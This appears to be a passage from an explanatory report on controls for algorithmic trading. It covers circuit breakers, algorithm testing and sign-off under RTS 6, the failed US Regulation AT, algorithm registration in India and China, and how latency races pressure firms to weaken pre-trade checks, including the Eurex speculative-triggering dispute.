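Halts might cause the panic they are meant to prevent. A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts, and if enough traders do this, they push the price to the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, studied whether traders rush to sell as a US market-wide halt approaches, which is known as the magnet effect. Its researchers took shares from either side of the cutoff for membership of the S&P 500 and compared returns, volatility, trading costs and the balance of buy and sell orders before and after each halt. Markets Media reported that conditions generally improved significantly after a halt, and that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before one. This is evidence against a magnet effect in the US. But market-wide halts are rare,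 so the study rests on very few episodes, and markets might have calmed down after a sharp fall even without a halt. The federation also has an interest in the result, because the exchanges it represents run the circuit breakers.

In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index moved 5% and closed the market for the day when it moved 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first day of trading and again on the fourth, when the market closed within minutes of reopening after the halt. The authorities then suspended the system. Once the index had fallen 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day, so they had good reason to sell quickly. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and only a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Wider gaps should weaken the magnet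 effect, though the two markets also differ in many other ways.

When exchanges halt trading in many individual shares, funds that hold those shares can become mispriced. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, according to SEC staff. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and market makers normally keep its price close to the basket's value. Because some of those shares were halted or had not yet opened, market makers could not reliably calculate that value or hedge, and some funds traded far below what their holdings were worth.

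The evidence supports short halts that cover all linked markets and leave plenty of room before the next threshold. The evidence on how long a halt should last is much weaker. A US advisory committee thought CME's five-second halt had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### What a pause adds to a kill switch

A kill switch removes one firm's orders, so someone has to know which firm to stop. A circuit breaker triggers on price alone, so it can stop a fall before anyone understands the cause, even if every algorithm is working properly.

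A halt also gives buyers time to arrive. Suppose a fund has to sell 50,000 shares, and the waiting bids are for 10,000 at €40, 10,000 at €38 and 30,000 at €35. Selling immediately would bring in an average of €36.60 a share. If a five-minute halt attracts bids for another 40,000 shares at €39, the fund can sell everything in the auction at €39. But if the price is falling because of bad news, the extra bids may never come, and the halt only delays the loss and prevents people from selling in the meantime.

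The length of a halt determines who can use it. According to the official report on the 2010 flash crash, reprinted in part in Misunderstood Finance (2010), a pause can give traders time to reassess their strategies and also allow time "for algorithms to reset their parameters". Five seconds may be plenty for a program, but a person can do little more in that time than notice that trading has stopped. Five or fifteen minutes is long enough for a person to read the news, check a position and telephone another firm.

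A faulty algorithm can carry on selling when the market reopens after a halt, so someone at the firm has to use the pause to find the fault. Exchange staff may have to alert the firm to the problem. On 2 May 2022 Nasdaq's staff worked out that Citigroup was the largest seller and tried to reach its registered head of trading, who no longer held that job. After several more calls they learned the cause at 11:09 local time, 72 minutes after Citigroup's trader had placed the orders.

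## Testing, sign-off and registration of algorithms

Limits, kill switches and trading halts control algorithms that are already running, when people have only seconds or minutes to act. People may have weeks before an algorithm goes live, and RTS 6 requires firms to use some of that time to test it and to make someone responsible for its release. American rules concentrate more on the people behind the algorithm. An attempt to write detailed US rules for futures traders failed in 2020 after a long dispute over access to firms' source code.

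### Tests before the first order

A firm covered by RTS 6 must have a clear method for developing and testing its algorithms. Senior management designates a person to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. According to the European Commission's text, the method must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, obeys the venue's rules and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working in a stressed market, and the firm must be able to switch it off in those conditions if necessary.

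The most basic check is the conformance test, which shows whether the algorithm and the exchange interpret each other's messages correctly, but not whether the trading strategy is sound. For example, if an exchange switches from receiving prices in hundredths of a euro to ten-thousandths, an algorithm that still sends 4,000 to mean €40 would offer shares at €0.40. Firms must run the test when they join a venue, when the venue materially changes its systems, and before they deploy or materially update an algorithm.

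Firms test how a strategy behaves by running the algorithm in a simulation, separately from their live systems and typically against recorded prices or invented scenarios. An exchange or a supplier may provide the test environment, but the firm remains fully responsible for the testing.

Recorded data has a serious flaw because it cannot react to the simulated algorithm's trades. Since recorded volume is fixed, replaying an ordinary day would not have revealed the loop behind the flash crash of May 2010, in which a fund's sales helped to raise the trading volume its algorithm was following.

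The firm then trades live on a small scale. Before deployment it must set limits on the number of instruments and venues, the strategy's positions, and the price, value and number of orders. It might start with one company's shares on one exchange and widen the limits over several weeks.

A small pilot is much more likely to find common faults than rare ones. If a fault affects one order in 10,000, a pilot of 200 orders has about a 2% chance of revealing it, and the firm would need about 30,000 orders for a 95% chance. Testing new code also cannot reveal that staff later failed to install it on every server, as happened at Knight Capital, where they missed one of eight.

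The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes how ten principal trading firms of different sizes test and release algorithms. The firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, and the better firms sent small pilot trades and examined them closely. Many gave an established algorithm the same review as a new one before using it in another market.

Simulation was less consistent. Some firms simulated past periods of stress and added new ones as they occurred, while others ran unsophisticated tests or did not seem to consider many market conditions. Some tested mainly whether the algorithm worked, and relied largely on later surveillance to identify potentially abusive trading. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and in some cases lacked a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them. This is hard to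 reconcile with a firm's full responsibility for testing.

One gap in RTS 6 is that it requires sign-off only for algorithms "leading to order execution". A firm might argue that this excludes a program that picks shares and passes its choices to a separate execution algorithm. ESMA's 2026 briefing makes that argument harder to make, because it treats automated signals as part of algorithmic trading if they influence an order's parameters. But the briefing does not discuss this limit on the sign-off requirement.

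### When a change needs a new test

Firms adjust their algorithms constantly and could not repeat every test each time. RTS 6 therefore requires a person designated by senior management to review each material change before it goes live, with larger changes needing a deeper review. The firm must record what the change was, when it was made, and who made and approved it. It must also tell traders, risk staff and compliance staff about any change to how the system functions.

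The regulation does not define "material change". ESMA now describes it as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risk profile or its compliance with the rules. Its examples include new pricing logic, a different way of slicing orders, a move into another type of asset, a replacement data feed and retraining a machine-learning component. Since almost any edit "may" alter behaviour, firms still have to decide for themselves which changes are material.

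ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when a parameter moves by more than 10%, and a trader raises the algorithm's usual order size by 2% every week. No single increase triggers a test, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times as large. The firm can avoid this by comparing each new setting with the last tested version instead of last week's. The fifth increase would then trigger a test, because it brings the total change above 10%.

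What a firm counts as one strategy also matters. ESMA has seen a risk that a firm may treat many instruments and venues as a single strategy, or claim to have thousands of strategies. The first could let a firm test a market-making program once and then use it in very different markets. The second produces so many separate records that a supervisor would struggle to tell which strategy caused a problem. ESMA therefore describes a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective and produces trading behaviour that others can observe and distinguish. Firms and supervisors could still disagree about whether making markets in 500 shares is one strategy or several.

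Developers have a reason to class a change as minor, because that avoids a delay. Most of the ten firms in the FCA's review had a clear definition of a material change, but some had not documented one. Some firms had processes to catch material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Others required a senior manager to approve every change, however small.

Checking how changes are classified seems a better use of senior people's time than approving every change. If a firm makes 50 changes a week and its senior manager spends ten minutes on each, approvals take more than eight hours a week. The manager will probably start approving them without much thought, as traders do with pop-up warnings. A second developer could catch important changes with less work by sampling those classified as minor.

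### The annual self-assessment

Once a year the firm must examine its algorithms, its approval procedures, its plans for emergencies and its overall compliance. The risk management function writes a validation report with help from technical staff. The internal audit function, if the firm has one, checks the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies identified in the report.

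ESMA wants the self-assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether the firm complies with each relevant one. This exposes omissions that a supervisor could easily miss in a general essay on the firm's controls. The FCA found that some firms had not addressed certain requirements at all, such as those on IT outsourcing and training for compliance staff.

The yearly exercise includes the stress test at twice the six-month peak in messages. The firm must also run a test at twice its highest trading volume. ESMA accepts that the trading-volume test is harder, because it covers everything from creating an order to processing the completed trade, and asks only for reasonable assurance.

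The regulation does not specify whether the peak is the busiest day or the busiest second, and the choice can determine whether a firm passes. Suppose a firm's busiest day had 4 million messages. If it spreads 8 million evenly over an eight-and-a-half-hour test, its systems handle about 260 a second. They might pass that test but fail in a real market when 5,000 messages arrive within one second. A more informative test would also double the number of messages in the firm's busiest second.

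Twice the recent peak may also be too low if the previous six months were quiet. In autumn 2019, the data generated by trading in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on US dollar interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. That figure covers the whole market, so the increase at an individual firm may have been smaller or larger.

Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and must stay in continuous contact with people who know the details. At some of the ten firms the FCA reviewed, compliance staff questioned developers closely before a release. At others, they lacked the technical knowledge to challenge trading behaviour effectively, and some did not understand the pre-trade and post-trade controls well. A compliance officer's approval adds little scrutiny at those firms.

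The FCA concluded that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls and that self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018. These findings are encouraging, but the sample is small and the FCA worked from the firms' own reports, a data request and meetings. It does not describe testing the controls itself. Most of its criticisms concern how firms test, what they document and how well compliance staff understand the technology, all of which depend on people's judgement.

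The FCA used attestations, which are formal statements from a firm that it will take, or has taken, a particular action. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, confirms that it used them with two of the firms. It also shows that the FCA had sent no further data requests since finishing the review. But the reply dates from September 2025, only a month after the FCA published its findings, so it is weak evidence that the FCA did not follow up.

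### Certifying controls and registering people

The American Market Access Rule requires a broker to review the effectiveness of its controls at least once a year and document the review, and its chief executive must certify each year that it did so. The rule does not require anyone to approve individual algorithms. The chief executive of a large broker cannot examine every limit personally and will usually rely on reports from subordinates. The certificate is still useful because signing it gives the chief executive a reason to ask questions that might otherwise be raised only by staff several levels below.

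Since January 2017, FINRA has required anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares to register as a securities trader and pass an exam. The same applies to anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day. FINRA explained in Regulatory Notice 16-21 that it wanted at least one registered person to understand both the intended strategy and its technical implementation. A junior programmer who works under a registered lead developer does not have to register.

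The exam mainly covers trading rules, so passing it doesn't show that someone can write reliable software. It does make it harder for a developer to claim ignorance of the rules on manipulation. Registration also brings developers under FINRA's authority as individuals, so FINRA can discipline them. But FINRA oversees only its members, and only in securities. A programmer who writes an algorithm for share-index futures doesn't need to register, even if the strategy is almost identical to one for securities.

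Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can fine or ban that manager, provided it can prove that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Below that level, the firm must certify every year that the people who approve the deployment of trading algorithms are fit for the job.

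This gives a senior manager good reason to keep evidence of careful approval, such as test results and notes of the questions asked. It may also encourage paperwork meant mainly to protect the manager. RTS 6, by contrast, requires a designated person to authorise an algorithm but specifies no consequence for someone who approves one carelessly.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

American futures markets came close to having much more detailed rules. In 2015 the CFTC's commissioners voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Firms that traded futures with their own money, by algorithm and through direct access to an exchange, would have had to register, apply risk controls, send annual reports to the exchanges, and meet standards for developing, testing and monitoring their systems. The CFTC did not plan to approve or test algorithms itself.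 Commissioner Giancarlo (2016) counted this in the proposal's favour in *Opening Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo before the CFTC Staff Roundtable*.

The provision on source code, the human-readable text of a program, caused the most trouble. It would have required firms to keep their code in a repository and open it to inspection without a subpoena, under the CFTC's ordinary record-keeping rules. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable asset, because a rival who obtained it could copy the firm's strategy or trade against it.

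The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) set out a revised version. By then the agency had received dozens of comment letters and held a public meeting. The main changes were these:

| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | possibly thousands, by some commenters' estimates | about 120, above a minimum trading volume |
| Risk controls | at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange | at the exchange and either the trading firm or its broker |
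| Yearly duty | report to the exchanges | shorter certificate |
| Access to source code | under ordinary record-keeping rules | subpoena, or a "special call" that the commissioners approve |

The minimum was 20,000 contracts a day, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal*. A special call is a demand for information the CFTC makes as part of its market oversight. Staff may normally ask for any record a registered firm must keep, without a subpoena or a vote, so the agency's chairman, Timothy Massad, argued that requiring the commissioners' approval was a significant concession. The CFTC added that it had never intended to collect all firms' code routinely.

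FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, reported that the commissioners voted two to one to put the revision out for comment. Giancarlo (2016) pointed out in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that the CFTC could already obtain source code with a subpoena. A subpoena lets the owner challenge the scope and timing of the demand, whereas a special call would give the owner no say. The special call would not be faster either, because both required a vote of the commissioners.

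Giancarlo also doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe. Hackers had recently broken into other federal agencies, and the CFTC's own servers had crashed in an attack days earlier. The rule did not require staff to read code at the firm's premises or on computers without an internet connection. Foreign governments might cite the rule as a precedent for demanding American companies' code. Firms that used a supplier's software would have had to hand over code they did not control. FIA's president, Walt Lukken, supported stronger risk controls but could not accept the provision, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns*.

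The case for access is that supervisors may need to understand a market disruption before they suspect anyone of breaking the law, and a subpoena is a heavy-handed way to do that. Giancarlo's argument about speed is hard to answer, but the CFTC could have met several of the security concerns by inspecting code on site. It could also have separated the duty to preserve code from the dispute about access, by requiring firms to keep old versions and using subpoenas to obtain them. If a firm has already overwritten the version that caused an accident, a subpoena cannot recover it.

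An investigator would often learn less from the code alone than both sides implied, because an algorithm's behaviour also depends on its settings, the market data it received and the version installed on each server. To reconstruct an accident, the investigator would need records of all of these, similar to the change records that RTS 6 requires.

### Three principles for the exchanges

The CFTC did not finish the rule under Giancarlo, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019. In June 2020, under his successor, Heath Tarbert, the agency voted three to two to withdraw the proposal. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC rejected three elements of the proposal outright: registration of firms that hold no customers' money, access to source code without a subpoena, and detailed lists of risk controls.

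Tarbert argued that Regulation AT would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures trading volume had since grown by over 50%. Commissioner Brian Quintenz thought exchanges and trading firms already had strong incentives to prevent accidents. The two dissenters, Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, accepted that some objections to parts of the proposal were valid but saw no reason to discard the rest.

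In December 2020 the CFTC voted four to one to adopt a much shorter replacement, the *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021). The principles apply to futures exchanges, which had to comply by July 2021. An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. It must also put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls and promptly inform the CFTC of significant disruptions. The exchange satisfies the first two principles if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" for the purpose.

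Behnam, who voted against the principles, had observed that the proposed version was only three sentences long. He doubted that it required exchanges to do anything new, since the CFTC believed they were already dealing with most of the risks. He also thought its vagueness could give the agency a "blank check" to reinterpret the principles after the next accident. Exchanges that want to know their obligations in advance and critics who want stricter supervision could both find such principles unsatisfactory.

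The advocacy groups Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform objected that exchanges earn money from the traders they would have to restrain. An exchange that imposes costly controls may lose customers to a rival, so no exchange wants to be the first to impose them. The CFTC acknowledged the conflict of interest but did not expect controls to differ enough to make traders switch. It noted that it reviews exchanges' rule changes and had already enforced similar principles against a clearing house in 2019.

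The 2019 surge in Eurodollar futures messages partly supports both sides. Without any new rule, the exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and disconnected repeat offenders. But it acted only after the surge had begun, and Behnam argued that requiring limits on messages could have prevented it.

Most importantly for human oversight, the principles do not require a trading firm to test an algorithm, record its changes or have anyone sign it off. An exchange can impose such duties under its own rules, and some require firms to test their systems before connecting. Behnam led the CFTC from January 2021 to January 2025, but the agency did not revive Regulation AT in those years.

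### Registering algorithms in India and China

Most of the ten firms in the FCA's review keep a complete inventory of their algorithms. The best inventories describe what each algorithm is meant to do, who owns it, who may operate it and where it trades. These records stay inside the firm unless a supervisor asks for them. In the EU, a firm must notify its regulator and its trading venues that it trades by algorithm, but it does not have to register each algorithm with them first. Regulators in India and China ask for more before trading starts.

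India's securities regulator, SEBI, extended its system to ordinary investors in a circular of 4 February 2025. Brokers have to register algorithms with the exchange, which gives each one an identifier that its orders carry. They also need the exchange's approval to modify a registered algorithm. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs exceed ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. SEBI postponed the start several times, and the rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

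SEBI distinguishes algorithms by whether the user can see how they work. Registration is simpler if the logic is open and the user could reproduce it. A supplier whose logic is hidden must register with SEBI as a research analyst, keep a research report on each such algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. These rules directly address a problem the FCA found in Britain, where some firms relied on algorithms they did not understand well. However, a report written by the supplier may not be a very independent check.

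China's securities regulator, the CSRC, published trial rules for computerised trading in shares on 15 May 2024, and they took effect that October. Before they trade, investors must report the account, the source and amount of the money, any borrowing, the type of strategy, the maximum rate of orders and the software they use. Clients report to their broker, which checks the information. They must also report significant changes. Similar rules for futures followed in October 2025.

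High-frequency traders in China have additional duties, including reports on system tests and plans for failures. Under exchange rules that have applied since July 2025, an account counts as high-frequency if it sends or cancels at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day. Chinese share trading lasts four hours a day, so the daily figure averages about 1.4 a second, below the EU's threshold of four messages a second across a venue. The daily limit therefore includes accounts that send or cancel many orders over a day without ever being especially fast.

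Registration helps supervisors respond when a faulty algorithm disrupts the market. An exchange that can link each order to an identifier can find the source quickly and block that algorithm without stopping the broker's other customers. In May 2022, Nasdaq's staff had to make several telephone calls to learn why Citigroup was selling.

It is much less clear that registration prevents faults. An exchange that receives thousands of applications can check that the forms are complete but cannot study each program as closely as the firm that wrote it. A form that describes a strategy as market making does not reveal an error in the code. Brokers and investors may even become less careful if they take an exchange's approval as proof that an algorithm is safe. Even a short approval queue can delay urgent repairs, so an exchange needs a fast route for corrections and a way to check them afterwards.

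## What the checks cost in speed and what firms do about it

Pre-trade checks slow trading because every order has to pass them. Testing and registration can delay an algorithm's launch, but they don't slow its orders after that. Where the first order to arrive takes the whole profit, a firm gains by removing any delay, including one caused by a safety check. Some people in the industry therefore doubt that the checks can survive competition. Whether they are right depends on how much a few nanoseconds are worth and whether a firm's rivals have to accept the same delay.

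### A race for an outdated price

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at €40.02. The share-index future then jumps, and the shares are now worth €40.05. Several firms see the jump at almost the same moment and try to buy at €40.02, while the market maker tries to cancel its offer. If a buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, that buyer makes €30 at the market maker's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping.

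The exchange processes messages one at a time, so even if ten firms are equally fast, one of them must come first. If the market maker is one of the ten, it cancels its offer in time in one race out of ten and loses €30 in the other nine. It covers these losses by leaving a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, which raises costs for everyone who trades with it.

A firm that becomes slightly faster gains:

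gain per day = races per day × rise in the chance of winning × average prize

For a long time nobody could work out these numbers, because ordinary market data records only successful orders and cancellations. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used data that also includes attempts to buy or cancel that arrived too late. The FCA, where two of them worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange in the 350 largest UK shares over 43 trading days from August to October 2015.

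They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same quote, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to be so close together that the second could not be a reaction to the first. These are the main results for the hundred largest shares, except that the winning margins cover all 350:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share | 537 a day, about one a minute |
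| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Median winning margin | 46 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume in races | 22% |
| Average prize | £1.95 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

The races in an average share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost. The exchange's gateways run their own checks on each message, and the time these checks take varies slightly.

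Race profits averaged 0.42 basis points across all trading, or 42p on a £10,000 trade. That hardly matters to a household, but it adds up for a large fund. Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about £60 million a year in UK shares. Assuming that other exchanges resemble London's, they extrapolate to $5 billion a year in shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

Now suppose a firm wins 15% of the races in the hundred largest shares and would win 20% if it dropped its pre-trade check. The five points are an assumption, but the other figures come from the London data:

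54,261 races × 0.05 × £1.95 ≈ £5,300 a day

Over 250 trading days, the firm would gain about £1.3 million from one group of shares on one exchange by dropping the check. If dropping it led to one £50 million accident every hundred years, the firm would lose an average of £500,000 a year, less than half of what it gained. The firm also ignores the harm its accident would do to others and cannot lose more than it owns, so it might well drop the check without a rule requiring it.

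More recent figures are patchy. Aquilina and colleagues raised their worldwide estimate to $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy. Global Trading's *The need for speed* analysed 2.3 billion orders for DAX futures, contracts on the main German share index. The share of trades modified within a millisecond rose from 11% in 2019 to over 17% in 2024. This suggests that trading has become faster, but it doesn't measure the number or value of races.

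### How long a check takes

There are few independent measurements of pre-trade checks. The best public figures for programmable chips are still the vendor's claims that WatersTechnology reported. Markets Media's *Why the SEC's Market Access Rule is the Critical Test for Compliance*, from around 2012, put such checks in the range of nanoseconds but gave no measurements. Ordinary software is slower, usually needing microseconds to receive a message, compare it with a few limits and pass it on.

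| Event | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| Range of response times among the ten or so fastest firms at Eurex, 2025 | at most 0.043 |
| Check in a programmable chip, by the vendor's claims | under 0.06 to under 0.5 |
| Most common winning margin in London, 2015 | 5 to 10 |
| Fastest reaction to a message from the exchange in London, 2015 | 29 |
| Median winning margin in London, 2015 | 46 |
| A person presses a key when a light comes on | 200,000 to 250,000 |

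At the speed of trading in London in 2015, a half-microsecond check would have changed the result of few races. A five-microsecond software check would have made a firm lose many of the closest races, and a firm whose traders had to approve each order would have lost them all. At Eurex today, a firm that spent an extra 60 nanoseconds on a check would fall behind all of its ten or so fastest rivals. EU law requires those rivals to check their orders too, so their checks presumably take less than 60 nanoseconds or are done in advance.

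A firm can check orders in advance by preparing one for each likely price and testing it against the limits before the trading signal comes, so the machine then only has to pick the right one. The approval may be out of date by then, because another of the firm's algorithms could have used up the exposure limit a moment earlier. The firm can prevent this by counting every prepared order against its limit as if already sent, but that leaves less room for other trades.

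### What the SEC expected

All five SEC commissioners voted on 3 November 2010 to end naked access, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access*. The SEC wrote that the rule, by requiring checks on orders, would probably slow them down, reduce liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) and make trading more expensive. It also accepted that the rule could limit some smaller firms' algorithmic trading.

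Small firms had warned of this. A small broker that could not afford its own fast connection to each exchange relied on sponsored access to keep up with larger rivals. One commenter wrote that the delay from sending orders through a broker's systems would make some firms' algorithms useless and put them out of business. Others expected small market makers to leave, so that investors would have fewer firms to trade with. Markets Media reported fears of a two-tier market in which brokers would trade faster than their customers.

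The SEC estimated that the checks would also cost 1,375 brokers a total of about $113 million a year, or roughly $82,000 each. Commenters put the cost for a single firm at between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figure was an average and that most brokers already had much of what they needed. Even so, a fixed cost is a greater burden for a small firm, and the SEC conceded that some small brokers might merge as a result.

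The SEC responded to concerns about speed by saying that no broker, large or small, would be able to offer unfiltered access. It added that some brokers had refused to offer such access because of the risks, and that without a rule they could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it.

One commenter said trading firms could get around the delay by registering as brokers themselves. They would still have to check their own orders, but the orders would no longer have to pass through another company's systems. A large firm can do this much more easily than a small one.

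### What happened when the ban took effect

The last part of the rule, which covered the credit and capital thresholds, took effect in November 2011. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, used this change as a natural experiment. As the SEC had expected, the checks slowed orders, and some strategies that depended on speed left the market. But liquidity improved, although the SEC had feared it would worsen.

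They argue that market makers had more time to update their quotes when news arrived, and so lost less often to better-informed or faster traders (known as adverse selection) and could offer better prices. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the whole benefit went to the people trading against those quotes, through lower trading costs. This is what one would expect if market makers compete hard.

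The ban probably helped because it slowed clients who had been trading without checks, which let firms that already checked their orders catch up with them. A market maker's cancellation also adds no exposure, so a credit check need not delay it. If a sniper's order used to arrive after 50 microseconds and the market maker's cancellation after 60, delaying the sniper by 20 microseconds would let the cancellation arrive first.

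This one episode is limited evidence. All US brokers faced the same deadline, so there was no similar group of American brokers without the ban to compare them with. The euro crisis also made markets turbulent that autumn, which makes it harder to isolate the ban's effect. Checks have become much faster since 2011, so introducing them today might have a smaller effect. The SEC required the checks mainly to prevent accidents, and better liquidity doesn't show that they did.

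The result weakens the argument that safety checks harm investors by slowing the market. The firms that lost most were those that profited by trading against market makers' quotes before the market makers could cancel them, and the investors who traded with market makers gained.

### When competition defeats a check

A check that delays every firm by the same amount leaves the order of arrival unchanged. If three firms respond in 20, 25 and 30 nanoseconds, a 60-nanosecond check raises their times to 80, 85 and 90, and the same firm is still first.

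Without a binding rule, each firm has a reason to drop its check, even if all of them would prefer to keep theirs. Suppose two equally fast firms share €100,000 a day in race profits. If one drops its check and then wins 90% of the races, it gains €40,000 a day. Once the other firm drops its check too, each earns €50,000 again and neither has any protection. A rule binding both firms leaves their profits at €50,000 each and keeps the protection. This is the strongest economic argument for compulsory checks, and it is probably why some firms that generally oppose new rules can accept this one.

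In practice, checks delay some firms more than others. A firm with a 50-nanosecond check beats an otherwise identical firm whose check takes 60, so firms compete to make their checks faster. This has some benefits, since it is one reason checks now take nanoseconds, but firms may also save time by checking less. Theo Hildyard of the software company Progress asked Markets Media whether controls could ever be effective when firms will tend to make them "as quick—and therefore simple—as possible".

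The slowest checks are those that need information from elsewhere. A chip can compare an order's size with a stored limit almost instantly, but adding up a firm's exposure across several exchanges takes longer because the data has to travel. Light takes about 170 microseconds to travel between data centres 50 kilometres apart, which is longer than most of the London races. A fast firm will therefore prefer a fixed limit for each exchange, which the SEC allows.

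Loosening a limit saves no time, because comparing an order with a limit of €5 million takes just as long as comparing it with one of €500,000. A loose limit does block fewer good orders, but for race orders this gain is small. A firm that wins 20% of the races in the London example earns about £21,000 a day. If a tight limit blocks one good order in 200, the firm loses around £106 a day. Firms are more tempted to loosen limits in a volatile market, when ordinary limits start to block many orders just as trading is most profitable. Firms that widen their limits at such times may forget to narrow them again, as Citigroup did after March 2020.

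Firms can also choose where to trade. The SEC wanted one standard for all American share exchanges partly because traders would otherwise favour the venue with the weakest checks. But its rule does not cover futures, and a firm that wants to bet on the S&P 500 can use either futures or a fund that trades like a share. Checks run by the exchange avoid part of this problem because everyone who trades there has to pass them, so no member can gain from faster or simpler ones.

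Exchanges have mixed incentives, however, because they sell speed. Eurex offers a connection that it describes as a few microseconds slower than its fastest one. That difference is many times longer than a check in a programmable chip takes, so a firm loses far more speed by buying the slower connection than by running a thorough check.

### Speculative triggering at Eurex

The fastest firms at Eurex have removed almost every delay, including the time it takes to decide. In speculative triggering, a firm starts sending an order before it has decided whether to trade. According to Deutsche Börse, this works because its network switches forward a message while it is still arriving, so the first bytes reserve a place in the queue for the next switch.

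Eurex has tried several times to contain the practice. It charges members that send too many messages, but Deutsche Börse Group (2021) reported that changes to these fees helped only for a limited time. Speculative messages became a burden on the system, and more and more of the unwanted orders ended up in the order book. In July 2020, after a delay because of the pandemic, Eurex (2020) introduced addresses to which firms can send unwanted messages for the network to discard. This protected the order book, but firms still had an incentive to send speculative messages.

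Eurex also limits how many frames, or complete units of network data, a firm may send over each fast connection. It raised the limit to 600,000 a minute in November 2023 (Eurex (2023)) and to 30,000 a second in March 2024 (Eurex (2024)).

The French trading firm Mosaic Finance alleges that rivals found a gap in this limit. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*, Mosaic says they sent millions of fragments a second, each too incomplete to count as a frame. When real market data arrived, a firm could use the latest fragment as the start of its order. Mosaic tried the technique over ten sessions in April and May 2024. It says it gained 3.2 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about a metre, and that its chance of being first in DAX futures rose from 7% to 28%.

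Mosaic estimates that it was missing out on €75 million of revenue a year. The formula for the value of speed offers a rough test. If the chance of winning rises by 21 percentage points and the gain is €75 million, the races must be worth about €357 million a year. That is several times the estimate for all UK shares in 2015. It is possible, because Eurex's futures are among the most heavily traded in Europe, but Mosaic extrapolated from a short test and has an interest in a high figure.

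A 60-nanosecond safety check lasts almost twenty times as long as the advantage that Mosaic says quadrupled its chances. If the hit rate is even roughly right, a firm that ran such a check while its rivals did not would win hardly any of these races.

Eurex rejects the allegation. It permits what it calls advanced speculative triggering. It argued that the limit did not apply to bytes sent before a frame begins, because they are not part of a frame. It also said that its audits had found no abuse and that the practice accounted for a small share of trading. In December 2024 a court in Wiesbaden ruled that Mosaic had no right to make the state supervisor act, because the supervisor works for the public, not for individual firms. The court did not decide whether the practice broke the rules. Mosaic complained to ESMA in February 2025.

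Eurex then announced in a circular that its limit would cover packets instead of frames from 20 April 2026. The numbers stayed the same. According to Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, the new limit includes irregular fragments, and firms may not send traffic in any way designed to get around it. The traders it spoke to regarded this as a ban on the technique. Eurex said that it was not prohibiting advanced speculative triggering, only clarifying how it enforces existing limits. Data on reaction times since April should show who is right, but there seems to be no published analysis of it yet.

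The dispute has spread to other exchanges. Global Trading reported that by February 2026 the New York Stock Exchange, the Hong Kong exchange and the American exchange group Cboe had clarified that they ban the corrupted form of speculative triggering. In March the SEC suspended Cboe's rule after objections from PTG, which represents principal trading firms. Mosaic had accused the state supervisor in Hesse of failing to supervise Eurex.

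Competition weakened Eurex's rules in this case, at least for a time. If Mosaic is right, firms stayed within the limit as Eurex measured it while defeating its purpose. But competition also brought the matter to light. Mosaic investigated because it was losing races, and it had the equipment to find something that Eurex said its own monitoring had not detected.

Speculative triggering also makes it harder to define a pre-trade check. The rules require a check before the firm submits the order, but here the firm sends the first part of the message before it has decided whether to trade. A firm could still comply by checking the prepared order beforehand, or by completing the message only if the order passes. A supervisor would then have to look at when the message was completed, because the time the first bytes left is of little use.

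### Making speed less valuable

An exchange can reduce what traders gain by being first, instead of policing each new technique. One way is a speed bump, a short, deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Like a safety check that slows everyone equally, a delay that applies to everyone does not change who arrives first. IEX's delay helps mainly because the exchange can update the prices of certain waiting orders during that time, before a sniper reaches them.

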